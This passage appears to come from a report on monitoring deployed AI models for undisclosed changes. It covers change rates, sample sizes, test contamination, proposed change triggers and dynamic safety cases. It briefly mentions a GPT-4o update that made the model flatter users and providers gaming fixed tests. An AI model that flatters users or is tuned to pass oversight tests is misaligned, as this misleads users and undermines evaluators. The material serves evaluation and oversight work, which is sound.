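The same assumptions show how much time a customer would spend relying on an estimate for an older version. If the customer tests at the start of an interval of length $T$, the expected time before the first change, counting only time within the interval, is

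$$\int_0^T e^{-\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}.$$

Dividing this by $T$ gives the share of time that the latest test describes the current system. The table gives the remaining share.

| Time between tests | Chance of no detected change before the next test | Share of time with an outdated test, at 0.86 changes a year | The same, at 0.43 changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 93% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
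| 3 months | 81% | 10% | 5% |
| 6 months | 65% | 19% | 10% |
| 12 months | 42% | 33% | 19% |

The last column uses an upper limit for OpenAI because Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation across 19 OpenAI endpoints. If the true rate were $\lambda$ changes per endpoint per year, the chance of detecting none would be $e^{-6.9\lambda}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about 0.43. The 95% upper limit is therefore 0.43 changes a year, and at that rate an endpoint has a 65% chance of going a full year without a detected change. At Fireworks' rate of 2.2 a year, the chance is 11%.

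These figures are rough. With only 37 changes, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.6 and 1.2 a year, which puts the one-year chance between 30% and 54%. The average endpoint was monitored for less than three months, so the one-year figure is an extrapolation. It assumes that a provider's habits stay the same and that updates don't cluster around events such as a new model release.

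The calculation also assumes that all endpoints change at the same rate, which is doubtful because providers differ. If half of all endpoints never changed and the other half changed an average of 1.72 times a year, the overall rate would still be 0.86 changes a year, but 59% of endpoints would go a year without changing, not 42%. A customer should therefore use the rate for its own provider if there is enough data, and its own monitoring records if it has any.

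The result also depends on the detection rule. The rate found with border inputs was about 2.4 changes a year, estimated from only eight events. At that rate, an endpoint would have a 30% chance of going six months without a detected change and a 9% chance of going a year.

A detected change does not necessarily make a model less reliable. If a share $h$ of the changes pushes the failure rate above what the customer can accept, harmful changes occur at a rate of $\lambda h$. Nobody has measured $h$, but if it were 20%, the chance of a year without a harmful change would be 84%.

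Reliability can also fall without the monitor detecting anything, because the requests or the right answers have changed. These changes often happen on known dates, so a constant rate models them poorly. The shop knows when the holiday season starts, and a tax adviser knows when the new tax year begins. Both can schedule tests for those dates instead of spacing tests evenly.

### How many answers it takes to notice a decline

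A test that is too small will often miss a real decline, however frequently the customer repeats it. If an assistant's accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, a tester needs about 3,800 independent questions in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. Detecting a larger decline takes far fewer questions.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Questions needed in each round |
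|---|---|
| 89% | 14,700 |
| 88% | 3,800 |
| 85% | 680 |
| 80% | 200 |

If a person takes one minute to grade each answer, a round of 3,800 answers takes about 64 hours. Monthly rounds would need about 46,000 answers a year. Automatic grading is much cheaper, but someone has to check the grader, and a provider's update to the grading model can shift the scores.

A customer limited to about 7,700 answers a year could run two rounds of 3,800 or 12 monthly rounds of 640. Each monthly round would reliably detect only drops of about five points or more, but it would do so within weeks. If the customer keeps the monthly results, they can also compare six months of combined results with the previous six months, which detects a lasting two-point decline about as well as the two large rounds would.

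Frequent testing produces more false alarms. With 12 independent monthly comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. A stricter level reduces this chance, but the monthly tests then detect only larger declines. Alternatively, a monthly alarm can trigger a larger test instead of an immediate change to the product.

A customer can use cheap monitoring to decide when to run the large test. At 0.86 detected changes a year, a customer who ran it only after an alarm from log-probability tracking would run it less than once a year on the average endpoint, compared with 12 times on a monthly schedule. The customer would still need other ways to notice new kinds of requests and outdated answers.

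### Reusing old questions and adding new ones

Testers can need far fewer questions if they ask the same ones in both rounds. Some questions are hard and some are easy, and this adds noise when the two rounds use different questions. With $r$ and $s$ again standing for the shares of answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the number of questions needed for 80% power is about

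$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[r+s-(r-s)^2\right]}{(r-s)^2}.$$

If accuracy falls from 90% to 88% because 3% of answers became wrong and 1% became right, the tester needs about 780 questions instead of 3,800. If 5% became wrong and 3% became right, the number rises to about 1,560. If the results of the two rounds are unrelated, $r$ is 10.8% and $s$ is 8.8%, and the formula gives 3,800 again. Reusing questions therefore reduces the number needed only to the extent that the system tends to get the same ones right each time.

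Old questions also lose value with time, as right answers change and customers begin to ask about other things.

Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, even from private conversations if the provider's terms allow training on them. Companies that sign the EU Code promise not to train on the tests of independent evaluators they give access to, unless the evaluators agree. That promise doesn't cover customers' own tests, so customers have to check how the provider's terms allow their data to be used.

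Even if the provider does nothing, a customer can spoil a test by fitting the system prompt to it. If the shop's staff rewrite the prompt every time the assistant fails one of the January questions, its score on those questions will rise, but it may be no better at anything else.

Testing on fresh questions drawn at random from recent requests reveals these problems. If the assistant scores 95% on the old questions and 90% on the new ones, the old score no longer describes current use. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 430 questions of each kind. The gap may mean that the old questions have leaked or that the new ones are harder. If a snapshot that predates any leak is still available, the tester can run both sets on it. A similar gap there suggests that the new questions are harder.

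The regression set that Abbas and colleagues recommend is therefore best for measuring change between versions, and their fresh set is best for estimating the current failure rate. One practical arrangement is to replace a quarter of the questions every three months, so that three-quarters of the set carries over to the next round and each question stays in use for a year. The staff can then use the replaced questions to improve the prompt, since those questions no longer count towards the score.

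### Triggers that start different duties

Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules depend on terms such as "material change" without tying them to clear thresholds for a model's behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold for substantial modifications, but it is based on computing power and mainly concerns fine-tuning. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

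| Trigger | Examples | What the provider must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Re-evaluate the model in full |
| Drift | A large enough shift in replies to a big, fixed set of prompts, or in how often the output follows a required format | Update the documentation |
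| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing limits or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

This arrangement requires the most expensive work only for the changes most likely to matter. A provider that edits a system prompt every week could log each edit without repeating its whole safety evaluation. A customer could use the log to decide when to re-test.

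The component trigger would have covered at least two of the changes behind the complaints about Claude Code in 2026, the lower reasoning effort and the brevity instruction. It would have been less useful for bugs such as the one that discarded the model's reasoning, because a company can't log a fault it doesn't know about. The drift trigger might catch some such bugs, but only if the fixed prompts reproduce the conditions that cause them.

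Abraham and Bucknall describe their numerical thresholds as illustrations and leave open how to set them. The size of the test limits how small a drop in accuracy can usefully serve as a threshold. If a model with a steady accuracy of 90% is tested on two independent rounds of 1,000 questions, its score will fall by two percentage points or more about 7% of the time. A provider that had to re-evaluate its model after every two-point fall would therefore fairly often do so when the model's accuracy had not changed.

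All three triggers concern changes to the provider's system. They miss changes in what customers ask, because the prompts are fixed, and answers that become outdated while the model stays the same. The proposal is narrower than the EU Code, which counts material changes in use. A deployer would have to add its own triggers, such as a change in company policy or in the mix of requests.

Abraham and Bucknall also warn that any threshold gives providers an incentive to optimise for the test. A provider could keep its scores steady on the fixed prompts while its model's behaviour changed elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders access to prompts that providers can't see, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it. Rotation gives up some of the precision that comes from repeating the same questions.

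### Safety cases that change during deployment

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An EU Model Report contains similar reasoning, and its list of expiry conditions shows how a safety case could be kept current. In December 2024, Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues proposed *dynamic safety cases* for advanced AI, borrowing methods from the self-driving car industry. Developers would write the argument in a form that software can check and attach measurable indicators to individual claims. When an indicator crosses its limit, the software flags the claim and the parts of the argument that depend on it, so people can revise those parts without starting again. The researchers demonstrated this on a template for the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

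The shop could build a small version from its January test, in which 21 of 1,000 requests failed. That puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 3.0%. If the shop can accept 4%, it can divide the remaining percentage point among the three kinds of drift.

| Claim | Indicator | Limit | Most it can add to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers ask for much the same things | Shift in the mix of requests, from the logs | 4 points | About 0.4 points |
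| The right answers haven't changed | Outdated entries among the 1,000 January answers | None found | 0.3 points |
| The system behaves as it did | Different outcomes when the shop re-runs the 1,000 January requests | None found | 0.3 points |

The first row assumes that the gap between the assistant's best and worst kinds of request stays near nine points. The other two rows are based on a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the rate of cases when none are found in 1,000. The shop can check the mix of requests every day at almost no cost, and staff can check the answer key whenever a policy changes. Only the last indicator requires running the model, which the shop can do when the returned model name changes or a monitor raises an alarm.

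In the shop's hypothetical year, the cut in the return period would have invalidated the second claim immediately, and the holiday disputes would have invalidated the first once the mix had shifted by more than four points. In each case, the shop would have known which part of its estimate to renew. The third limit is very strict because a single different outcome exceeds it, and ordinary randomness would often produce one. A shop whose assistant's outcomes vary a lot between runs would need a larger margin or repeated runs.

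Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic safety cases depend on the original argument being right. For example, a safety case built on OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would have shown no broken claims, because none of the required tests measured flattery.
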